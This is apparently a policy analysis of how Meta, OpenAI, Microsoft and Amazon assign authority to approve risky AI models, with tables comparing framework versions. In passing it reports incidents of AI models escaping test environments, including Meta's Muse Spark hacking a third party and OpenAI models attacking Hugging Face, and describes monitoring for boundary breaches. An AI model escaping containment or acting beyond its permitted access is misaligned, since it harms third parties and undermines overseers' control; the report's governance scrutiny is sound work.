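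The board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance". Under version 2 of the framework, it does not have to approve a model, hear about a risk determination or settle a dispute between the two officers. Unlike Anthropic's board, it does not have to approve changes to the framework either. Meta reviews the framework at least once a year, and the Director and the Chief AI Officer confirm each new version. The people who apply the thresholds can therefore also change them, although Meta has to publish a justification.

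### Decisions that version 2 does not assign

Version 2 is vaguer about decisions before release. Meta will continue developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the framework doesn't specify who decides whether they are. Presumably the Chief AI Officer does, since he oversees the whole process. The Chief AI Officer "and/or" the Director oversees the security of a critical model's weights. They have to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which gives an executive with commercial duties wide latitude.

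It is also unclear whether the officers must approve trials on a small percentage of users. If a model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than those Meta has already tried or released, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before the trial and must add safeguards if it finds materially higher risk. The framework's glossary counts these trials as deployment, so the officers' approval may well be necessary, but Meta also warns that some of its requirements do not apply to every kind of deployment.

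On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations and hacked a third party. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg with concerns that included Meta's "governance for authorizing reduced safety guardrails during model evaluation". Version 2 calls for tests on models without safeguards but does not specify who authorises them. The closest provision is the Director's general responsibility for risk assessment. A rule about approving models for deployment is little help when the harm happens during testing.

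### Who holds the two offices

Meta's Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, who joined in June 2025 and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to the company's public page, *Alexandr Wang*. He founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, in 2016 as a 19-year-old student. He still held the Meta post on 23 November 2026, according to The New Indian Express's *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

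Wang's other duties give him a strong interest in releasing models. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes a reorganisation in August 2025 that left him in charge of both the whole division and its TBD Lab, which develops the language models behind Meta's assistant. Under this structure, he approves models his own team has built. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) puts Meta's bet on AI at more than $100 billion and reports the finance chief's warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

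Wang may well take the risks seriously. In remarks that The New Indian Express reported in November, he called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced systems. He is also well placed to enforce a delay, since the people who would have to stop work report to him. But he has to weigh a delay against his own targets, and the only officer who shares the decision is his subordinate.

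Zuckerberg has no role in Meta's framework, whereas Anthropic's chief executive is one of that company's two approvers. Zuckerberg chose Wang for the job and could presumably overrule or replace him. If Zuckerberg pressed for a release, it would still be recorded under the framework as the Chief AI Officer's decision.

The Director is much harder to identify. The most obvious candidate is Summer Yue, the only contact listed on Meta's first Muse Spark report in April 2026 and one of two, with Nathaniel Li, on the Contemplating report in June. Neither report gives either person's title. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*, an online encyclopedia entry and not a strong source, calls Yue "a Director" at Meta Superintelligence Labs and a former director of safety and standards at Scale AI. Yue could therefore be the Director, but a company of Meta's size has many directors, and the contact for a technical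 report may not be the person who approved the model.

It would be useful to know who the Director is. If it is Yue, both decision-makers came from Scale AI, where Wang was chief executive, and an outsider might reasonably ask how often one would overrule the other. If it is someone else, the public has no way to judge that person's experience or independence. Meta could also replace the Director, or leave the post empty, without anyone outside noticing. Version 2, which appears to be still in force in December 2026, makes no provision for a vacancy. With the post empty, the Chief AI Officer could go on approving deployments alone, but only one of the two officers required to assign the risk level would be there to do it.

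## OpenAI: the chief executive decides, an advisory group recommends, a board committee oversees

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, decides whether a model is too dangerous, a judgment in which Meta's chief executive has no formal part. Version 2 of OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns all final decisions to "the CEO or a person designated by them". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, examines the evidence and recommends what to do, and a board committee can review the result.

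OpenAI's arrangement is simpler than those at Anthropic and Meta, where two people share the work and the rules for a disagreement are unclear. At OpenAI, the decision-maker's view prevails, but outsiders may not know who that is, because Altman can delegate the decision to anyone and the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose that he has done so.

### The beta framework of 2023

The roles go back to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023. A Preparedness team tested models, monitored misuse, forecast new dangers and kept a Scorecard that rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, led the team at first, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*.

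The team rated each model first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Changing a rating by one level could therefore stop a release. To change a rating, the team sent its case to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company. The group's chair forwarded the case, with draft next steps, to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defined, then as now, as the chief executive or a designated person. The leadership made the final decision, and the board could reverse it.

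OpenAI illustrated the process with two hypothetical cases. In one, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models and concludes that the next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The team reports this and asks for urgent treatment, but it cannot order a halt to training itself. The advisory group accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees, so OpenAI has to stop training the model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk down to high. The group then proposes safeguards, the chief executive approves them, and the board lets the decision stand.

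The beta let the chief executive decide without waiting for the advisory group, which had no power to "filibuster". The main check was the board, which received the team's monthly report and other documentation without having to ask. The leadership also had to consult the board when it appointed the group's members and chair.

The board did not have to approve a release, which went ahead unless the directors intervened. KION reported that the board had the final say, which was true if the directors disagreed with a decision.

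### What the Safety Advisory Group can do

OpenAI issued version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025 and dropped persuasion from the main categories of danger. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each category has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a new threat as deadly as the worst known pathogens. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical one.

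The advisory group works from two reports:

| Report | What it contains | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Results of automated tests, and anything that affects how to interpret them | Find that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend safeguards; find that it has not, and recommend no further action; ask for deeper testing, such as trials with human experts |
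| Safeguards Report | Ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence that they work, and the residual risk | Recommend deployment; ask for more evidence; find the safeguards inadequate, and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release |

Only models that seem likely to cross a threshold need new safeguards, and a Safeguards Report can reuse measures from earlier releases. The advisory group can seek independent expert opinion on either report. It also considers how much danger other companies' models already pose.

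The group also makes some decisions itself. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to a catastrophe and form the basis for the thresholds. It also makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. If the group decides that an update falls outside the framework, staff do not have to write the two reports, and Altman may never have a decision to make.

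The group's chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the framework does not mention a vote. The chief executive or his delegate appoints the chair and the members, who serve for one year and can be reappointed. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, and says the short terms are meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives. Short terms also make it easy to replace a chair who keeps recommending against releases without dismissing them. Version 2 no longer requires the leadership to consult the board about these appointments.

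The framework describes the members only as leaders from across the company. It does not name them or the chair.

### What the chief executive decides

Appendix B defines "OpenAI Leadership" as one person, though a reader of the main text could easily take the phrase to mean a committee. That person is responsible for "making all final decisions", which include accepting residual risk and choosing whether to deploy. This wording identifies Altman as the decision-maker more clearly than a general statement that he is responsible for safety would.

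Altman can reject the advisory group's recommendations and, as in the beta, can decide without the group. It is less clear how this fits with the rule that a High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. Under the framework, the group determines whether the safeguards meet that standard. If it concluded that a model's protections against bioweapons misuse were too weak, a strict reading of the rule would forbid deployment. But Altman makes all final decisions and can accept any residual risk, so he could judge the same protections good enough, and Appendix B seems to let his judgement prevail.

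Overruling the group would leave some evidence inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework. Outsiders would learn less, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not to disclose whether the group advised against them.

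Altman's power to delegate has no stated limits. Appendix B does not set a minimum rank for the delegate or exclude anyone because of their other duties, so he could choose an executive whose own product is waiting for approval. He could designate one person for every decision or a different person for each model. He has ordinary reasons to delegate, since OpenAI releases models often and many of the decisions must be routine. But outsiders can establish only that Altman or somebody he chose approved a particular model.

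In urgent cases, OpenAI can ask the advisory group to fast-track a report, and the chair should coordinate with the leadership on an immediate response. The beta gave the Preparedness team the right to request this, while Version 2 refers only to "we". The fast track speeds up the advice without changing who decides. Altman can act without the group, which helps in an emergency because he could halt a model at once, but he could also release one before the group had finished its review.

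Altman also makes the final decision on two matters that Anthropic reserves for its board, or for its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust together. One is whether to relax safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI can do this only if it finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework does not say who makes these judgements, so they presumably go to Altman through the usual process.

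The advisory group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the "standard decision-making process". Altman can therefore change the thresholds he applies, much as Meta's two officers can, although OpenAI's board could reverse the change.

### The board and its safety committee

OpenAI announced the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after the beta framework, with Altman among its first members. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent, without Altman, and announced that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The membership may have changed since then, and the framework does not list it. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary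 commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases.

Under Appendix B, the committee receives "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from the leadership. The appendix gives the full board, not the committee, the power to reverse a decision or impose a different course, although the September 2024 announcement suggests that the committee can at least delay a release.

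The board's power depends heavily on when it learns of a decision. Appendix B does not require Altman to tell the committee about a decision before OpenAI acts on it. If the directors learn about a release afterwards, they can order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but they cannot recall one whose weights the public has already downloaded.

Version 2 also left out the beta's promises to send the board a monthly report and relevant documents without being asked. The committee can still demand any information it wants, but it must know what to request.

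| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | The Preparedness team | Not specified |
| Who makes recommendations | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can reverse it | The board | The board |
| What the board receives | Monthly reports and relevant documents, automatically | Visibility into processes, and any reports its committee requires |
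| Who appoints the advisory group | The leadership, after consulting the board | The leadership |
| Who can request a fast track | The Preparedness team | OpenAI, with nobody specified |
| Outside checks on test results | Audits by independent third parties | Outside evaluations, if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them and they are feasible |

Most of the changes reduced what other people in the process were entitled to do or receive. The chief executive's powers stayed the same.

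### The compliance framework of May 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance framework for California and the EU, is much vaguer than Appendix B about who decides. A model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use, and OpenAI may deploy it, but the framework does not specify who gives the approval. OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

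The framework has a section on responsibility for managing risk, but it assigns that responsibility to companies rather than executives:

- OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law.
- OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code.
- The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees large-scale risks "for EU purposes".

Regulators can use the list to identify which company to pursue if something goes wrong, but not to find out who approved a model. On approvals, the section refers readers to Appendix B for "additional detail about our deployment governance".

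The legal effect of that reference is uncertain. It could make Appendix B part of the framework that California enforces, in which case OpenAI would risk a penalty if the wrong person approved a release. It could also be just a pointer to further reading, as the words "additional detail" suggest. The difference may not matter much in practice, because Altman can designate anyone and Appendix B does not require him to do it in writing, so the state would struggle to prove that an approver had no authority.

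The Irish board appears to fill the oversight role in the EU Code. OpenAI does not say what the board can do if it disagrees with Altman. As directors of the company that provides the models in Europe, its members could presumably refuse to put one on the European market, but the parent company could presumably replace them. The compliance framework does not assign the Code's other roles. But for EU purposes it is only a public summary, and OpenAI may assign them in the fuller version it keeps for the regulator.

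Neither framework specifies who could accept the risk if a model raised concerns only about harmful manipulation, such as election interference. The compliance framework covers manipulation and adopts California's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is much lower than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework. But Appendix B sets out a procedure for deployments under the Preparedness Framework, which excludes persuasion. The decision would probably fall to Altman, since the leadership makes "all final decisions". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests beforehand, so it may expect to have little to decide before a launch.

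Changes to the compliance framework follow a separate procedure. Proposals can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process, determines which updates are necessary, and presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight" rather than for approval.

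This procedure also clarifies that the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Appendix B gives the "OpenAI Board of Directors" the power to reverse decisions. It doesn't mention the Foundation, but the term presumably refers to the same directors.

### The Head of Preparedness is not the decision owner

OpenAI's two current frameworks give the Head of Preparedness no power over models, although the title suggests that its holder decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The title appears only in the list of people who can propose changes to the compliance framework.

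The Head of Preparedness's job is to prepare the evidence. Under the beta framework, the head managed the people who designed the tests, looked for dangers nobody had thought of, and made the case to the advisory group for a higher or lower rating. The group assessed that case and the chief executive decided. The head had no vote or veto, and could not delay a release while the advisory group considered an objection.

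Altman can overrule the testers' unfavorable findings, but their work still has a large influence on his decision because he cannot weigh a danger they missed. He also decides how much money and staff the work gets, because Appendix B makes the leadership responsible for resourcing the framework.

Version 2 had weakened the team's formal position well before the company reorganised it. The beta committed OpenAI to having a dedicated team, but version 2 does not mention the team in Appendix B or specify who compiles the Capabilities Report. OpenAI could therefore move the work elsewhere without amending its framework.

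### The reorganisation of summer 2026

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported on 11 July that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also wrote that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety.

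In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The change came weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and before an expected public share sale. OpenAI called the change "streamlining", according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026).

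On 18 August, OpenAI disputed the Financial Times's report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published this response.

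Despite the denial, the two accounts agree that different people lead the work on biological and cyber risks. They differ on whether those people still form a Preparedness team or belong to other teams that have absorbed its work. The spokesperson did not name the leaders, so Jain is the most senior person publicly connected with either area. The leaders are at most risk owners; OpenAI did not say that any of them, or Jain, could stop a release.

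It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran preparedness for about five months. He still works at OpenAI, but now on the implications of AI that repeatedly improves itself. OpenAI's statement mentioned neither a successor nor the title. If the post no longer exists, the list in the compliance framework is out of date, but six other parties can still propose changes.

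Both before and after the reorganisation, Altman or his delegate made the final decision on whether a model had reached a critical threshold. The Preparedness team never made that decision; it provided evidence, which the advisory group assessed. The Next Web therefore overstates the change when it argues that the decision moved from a named team to senior people in the teams that ship products. If OpenAI releases a dangerous model, the person accountable under the framework is the same as in 2023.

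The reorganisation could still make decisions worse by weakening the evidence behind them. With the work divided by subject, it may be nobody's main job to notice when two moderate dangers add up to a serious one. An expert in a research team may also find it harder to report a result that would delay colleagues' work. But, as The Next Web acknowledges, a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better and find its problems sooner. Jain's position should preserve some overview, but how much is hard to judge from outside.

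Jain may have a second role. Under Appendix B, the "safety organization leader" oversees the framework with the advisory group, and that title probably refers to the head of safety. If so, Jain supervises the people who prepare the evidence and also helps oversee the process for judging it. The July reports also raise a question about independence. If the head of safety answers to an executive who also runs research, concerns about a model may have to go through someone with a strong interest in finishing it.

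### Whether version 2 is still in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be current as of early December 2026, although the company has been working on a replacement since at least August. While it slowed development of a powerful model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it "will evolve" the framework to combine safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no date for the new version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the work as a rewrite of a document mostly dating from 2023.

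The revision is later than OpenAI had intended. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, though this was not a binding promise. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and still referred readers to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2. Altman and the advisory group therefore had to handle the company's first Critical model under a framework that required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not describe those safeguards.

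OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The company was working on a framework to codify this. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research through to public release.

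A rule about training would raise the question of who decides whether to stop a run, which Appendix B barely addresses. The appendix ties the advisory group's reviews to deployments, and the only specific power it gives the leadership over a model is to decide whether to deploy it. A training run may have many points at which someone could stop it, most of them long before anyone proposes a release. Altman's authority over "all final decisions" is broad enough to cover these points, but he is unlikely to be available at each of them.

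OpenAI has given some of this power to people far below the chief executive. Under monitoring rules it described in August, its systems alert the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have breached a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, without needing to consult the advisory group or the chief executive first. OpenAI did not say who can allow the activity to resume.

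## Microsoft and Amazon: senior executives identified by function

Microsoft and Amazon describe their decision-makers only by function and seniority, whereas outsiders know that OpenAI's decision belongs to Altman, although he can delegate it. Microsoft leaves the final decision to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)". Amazon relies on its "senior leadership" and sends warnings about dangerous models to three recipients, including the senior vice president whose team built the model. Both companies published their frameworks in February 2025, as they had promised in Seoul. Microsoft has revised its framework once, and Amazon does not appear to have revised its own.

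### How a model reaches Microsoft's Executive Officers

Under the February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first screen the company's most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. They do this at several points between early training and deployment, and at least every six months.

A model that shows frontier-level ability gets deeper tests for specific dangers and a score of low, medium, high or critical for each. In cybersecurity, a model scores medium if it partly automates phishing for an unskilled attacker, and high if it gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker real help with highly destructive attacks. Microsoft must bring high and critical scores down to medium or low before deployment. If it cannot, it promises to pause development as well as deployment.

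The Executive Officers then receive the scores from before and after mitigation, along with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation has to make the case that:

1. safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium
2. the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk
3. the safeguards and documentation will allow Microsoft to deploy the model in a secure and trustworthy way.

The officers make the final decision on the recommendation and are responsible for judging whether it reflects a "good faith attempt" to find out what the model can do and to reduce the risks. This duty is useful because an officer who approved a model after weak testing could not simply blame the testers. The framework does not explicitly let the officers order more tests, but they could presumably withhold approval until those tests were done.

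The conditions leave the officers a lot of discretion. The second requires them to weigh benefits against risks but doesn't specify whether the benefits are to Microsoft, its customers or the public. The first is hard to apply to loss of control and harmful manipulation, two of the five dangers on Microsoft's list, because Microsoft has not yet defined low, medium, high or critical for either. It added both in 2026 and is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

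Much also depends on who assigns the scores, which the framework does not specify. These assessors can consider how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Such comparisons could lower a model's score at Microsoft before the case reaches the officers, whereas Anthropic's board and Trust must approve heavy reliance on them.

Some models may never reach the officers. If the screening test finds nothing worrying, staff don't run the deeper tests, so there are no scores to send. The framework is less clear about models that score low or medium in the deeper tests. Its appendix allows their deployment under Microsoft's general rules for responsible AI and reserves "further review" for high and critical models, but the section on governance makes no such distinction. The officers might therefore see every model that has had the deeper tests, or only those that initially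 scored high or critical.

Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models, and it screens any that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A model that Microsoft only resells would apparently not need the officers' approval, unless the law makes Microsoft responsible for it.

### Who the Executive Officers are

The framework does not give the Executive Officers' names, titles or number. The plural suggests at least two, but there is no rule on whether they must all agree or one can approve a model alone.

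The capital letters suggest a defined term, but the framework doesn't define it. In US securities law, an executive officer is a company's president, a vice president in charge of a major unit or function, or someone else who makes company policy. Listed companies must name theirs to investors. If Microsoft uses the phrase in this sense, an outsider could narrow the search to a short list but would still have to work out which people on it are responsible for AI governance.

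Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* refers to a "central pre-release oversight process" that checks whether teams have dealt with risks appropriately. This is some evidence that product teams cannot approve their own releases, but this description does not identify who is in charge of the process.

The words "or their delegates" apply to all of the officers' tasks, including receiving the evidence, making the final decision and judging good faith, so even a complete list of the officers might not include the person who approved a particular model. Like OpenAI's, the framework sets no minimum rank for a delegate and does not require the company to disclose the delegation. A delegate could be the person who wrote the recommendation.

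Microsoft does require independence for a less important decision. Only internal experts who are not on the model development team can decide whether to bring in external evaluators. Microsoft could easily write a similar rule for delegates.

The delegates are probably senior, but an outsider can't tell how senior they will be from the term "Executive Officers", which only identifies who can delegate the decision.

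### The Chief Responsible AI Officer's role

Chief Responsible AI Officer is the only title in the governance section of Microsoft's framework that belongs to one person. The officer's stated duty is to review any updates to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them, not to make decisions about models. The framework does not specify who adopts the updates or whether the officer can block one.

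The Chief Responsible AI Officer could be one of the Executive Officers, since the title plausibly covers responsibility for AI governance. The officer could also be their delegate. But Microsoft uses separate terms for the two roles and does not connect them.

The framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight as part of Microsoft's general corporate governance. Staff do not have to tell the board about a decision on a particular model, and the board has no stated power to reverse one. Employees can report concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation.

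### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft's first version, from February 2025, has the same clause on the final decision, word for word. The main changes since then are to the list of dangers, the range of models covered and the timetable. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements at least every twelve months, rather than every six. It used to publish updates "where appropriate" and now publishes all material revisions within 30 days, which is also California's deadline.

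Microsoft said in the change log that it was responding to the EU Code and to the California and New York laws. New York had not yet dropped its requirement to designate senior compliance personnel, but Microsoft did not identify its Executive Officers in the revision. It may have thought that its existing reference to them was enough.

The February 2026 text appears to be the latest. Microsoft's next review is due by February 2027.

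### Who reviews a dangerous model at Amazon

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets a critical capability threshold for each of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A model reaches the cyber threshold, for example, if it would enable a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

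If a model exceeds a threshold, the framework sets out three steps:

1. The team that ran the tests reports the result to "Amazon senior leadership". The report goes to the senior vice president (SVP) for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.
2. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will know that they work, and approves the safeguards before deployment.
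3. Senior leadership reviews the results of tests on those safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision".

"Senior leadership" in the framework may mean just the three recipients, since the framework lists them as the people who receive a report to senior leadership. In that case, the head of the organisation that built the model, the head of security and a lawyer would together approve the safeguards. But the term could also mean a larger group that the three recipients are responsible for briefing.

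In the last step, senior leadership reviews a report as part of the go/no-go decision, but the framework does not specify who makes that decision. The same leaders probably do, because it would be odd for them to approve the safeguards and then leave the release to someone more junior. The framework also has no voting rule or procedure for resolving disagreements, for instance if the Chief Security Officer objects to a launch that the SVP wants.

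Some of these people are easier for an outsider to identify than others. Chief Security Officer is a common corporate title with one holder, but "legal counsel" could mean the company's top lawyer or any of its many others. Identifying the SVP requires knowing which executive is in charge of model development, and Amazon does not make that easy. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, gave the company no credit for an organisation chart because Amazon had not published one for the teams behind its Nova models.

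Including the Chief Security Officer gives the process some independence, because that officer presumably doesn't report to the head of model development. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, by contrast, reports to the executive who runs the laboratory. The Chief Security Officer's independence would be more useful if Amazon had explicitly given the officer the power to refuse.

The framework's governance section does not mention the chief executive or the board. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, would ordinarily count as senior leadership. The framework does not require staff to tell him about a model that could help someone build a weapon, though they surely would. It makes adherence visible across the company through a Responsible AI Governance Program, but does not identify who runs the program or specify whether they can stop a launch.

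The framework also covers less than Microsoft's. It restricts only public deployment, so it does not require Amazon to pause development of a model it cannot make safe, and it does not assign anyone to approve using such a model inside the company.

### When a model stays below the threshold

Amazon's senior leadership has a stated role only if a model exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the test results are reviewed "during launch processes", and the framework does not specify who reviews them.

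Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* that Nova 2.0 Lite was within all three thresholds. For the weapons threshold, Amazon hired an outside company, Nemesys Insights, to study whether the model helped people plan attacks. Nearly 800 people took part. The study put the model below the overall threshold but found that it gave "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, by improving the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring.

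The conclusion is defensible, because the threshold requires enough help for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and a better plan falls far short of that. But it was a judgement call that determined who had to be involved. If the testers had decided that the radiological result crossed the threshold, the framework would have required a report to the SVP, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel, and senior leadership would have had to approve the new filters. They decided it did not, so none of those executives had to see the result. Krishna and colleagues write only that "we" deployed additional safeguards in response to the finding.

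The testers also have some influence over what the thresholds mean. The report once describes the cyber threshold as the ability to turn a "non-expert" into a successful attacker, although the framework refers to someone moderately skilled. A model needs to be much more capable to help a complete novice, so more models would fall below the threshold under the report's wording. The report's conclusion uses the framework's wording, and the difference hardly mattered for Nova 2.0 Lite, which solved only 15% of 40 hacking challenges even with guidance, but it could matter a good deal for a stronger model.

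All eight authors belong to the Amazon Nova Responsible AI team. Judging by its name, the team was part of the organisation that built the model, or at least worked closely with it. Outside the company, Nemesys reviewed the results on weapons and METR reviewed those on AI research.

### Changes in Amazon's AI leadership

When Amazon published the framework, the SVP for model development was probably Rohit Prasad. Li Jia reported in July 2026 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that Jassy had created a unit for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2023 and put Prasad in charge of it.

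Peter DeSantis is the most likely current holder of the role. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) described him as Amazon's AI chief in June. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) gave his title in December as senior vice president for foundational AI models, custom silicon and quantum computing. That title fits the framework's description well, but Amazon has not publicly connected him with the role. Pieter Abbeel, who leads the frontier model team, could hold the role if he is also a senior vice president, but he probably runs the team day to day, with DeSantis as the senior vice president above him.

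Amazon did not have to change its framework when the SVP role passed from one person to another, because the framework describes the SVP by function. This is convenient for Amazon, but outsiders have to follow news about its management to know who receives the warnings.

DeSantis also has strong reasons to want a release. In June he said that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap within a year. He is responsible for the chips Amazon runs its models on, so a successful model helps two of his businesses. His position is much like Wang's at Meta, except that at least two other people at Amazon receive the report.

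The team that tests the models is harder to track. In July 2026 Amazon stopped developing most of the Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*. It also cut staff in the AGI unit and closed its AGI Lab, according to Li. The framework refers only to "the team performing" the evaluations, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the people who tested Nova 2.0 Lite still do this work.

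Parts of the framework now look out of date. Amazon lists its "AGI SF Lab" there among its investments in safety research, and this appears to be the lab it closed. The company promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, which does not oblige it to publish a new version. It was still relying on the framework in October 2025, when it explained its risk classification in a submission under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

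### Tracing an approval

Amazon released its frontier model Ergo on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026). Anyone can download its weights, so Amazon cannot withdraw it. The filters on Amazon's own servers, described in the framework as a "first and last line of defense", do not protect copies that run elsewhere. Who approved such a release therefore matters more than usual.

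To find out, an outsider would first need to know whether Ergo had exceeded a threshold. The cyber threshold is the most relevant, since Amazon designed the model for software engineering. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, which should help answer this. If Ergo exceeded a threshold, DeSantis probably received the report, and he and other senior leaders had to approve the safeguards. If it did not, the approval came through a launch process whose members Amazon does not identify. Amazon (2026) credits its announcement of the model to a team, Amazon Frontier Model Research, rather than to an executive.

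The same search at Microsoft would run into different obstacles:

| | Microsoft (February 2026) | Amazon (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the risk level | Not specified | Apparently the team that runs the tests |
| Who recommends what to do | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who makes the final decision | The Executive Officers or their delegates | Apparently "senior leadership", if the model exceeds a threshold; otherwise not specified |
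| Who oversees the decision | Internal audit and the board, in general terms | Not specified |
| Who can change the framework | Not specified, but the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes | Not specified |
| Whether the decision can pass to a delegate | Yes, with no stated limits | Not specified |
| The best public clue to a name | Microsoft's list of executive officers, if the term has its legal meaning | DeSantis's job title |

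Microsoft is clearer than Amazon about who has the power to decide. Its Executive Officers or their delegates make "the final decision", so a regulator could ask the company precisely who they are. An outsider is more likely to guess at least one name from Amazon's framework without the company's help, but that person may only have received a report.

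## Google DeepMind: councils and review forums, with no decision owner in the current framework

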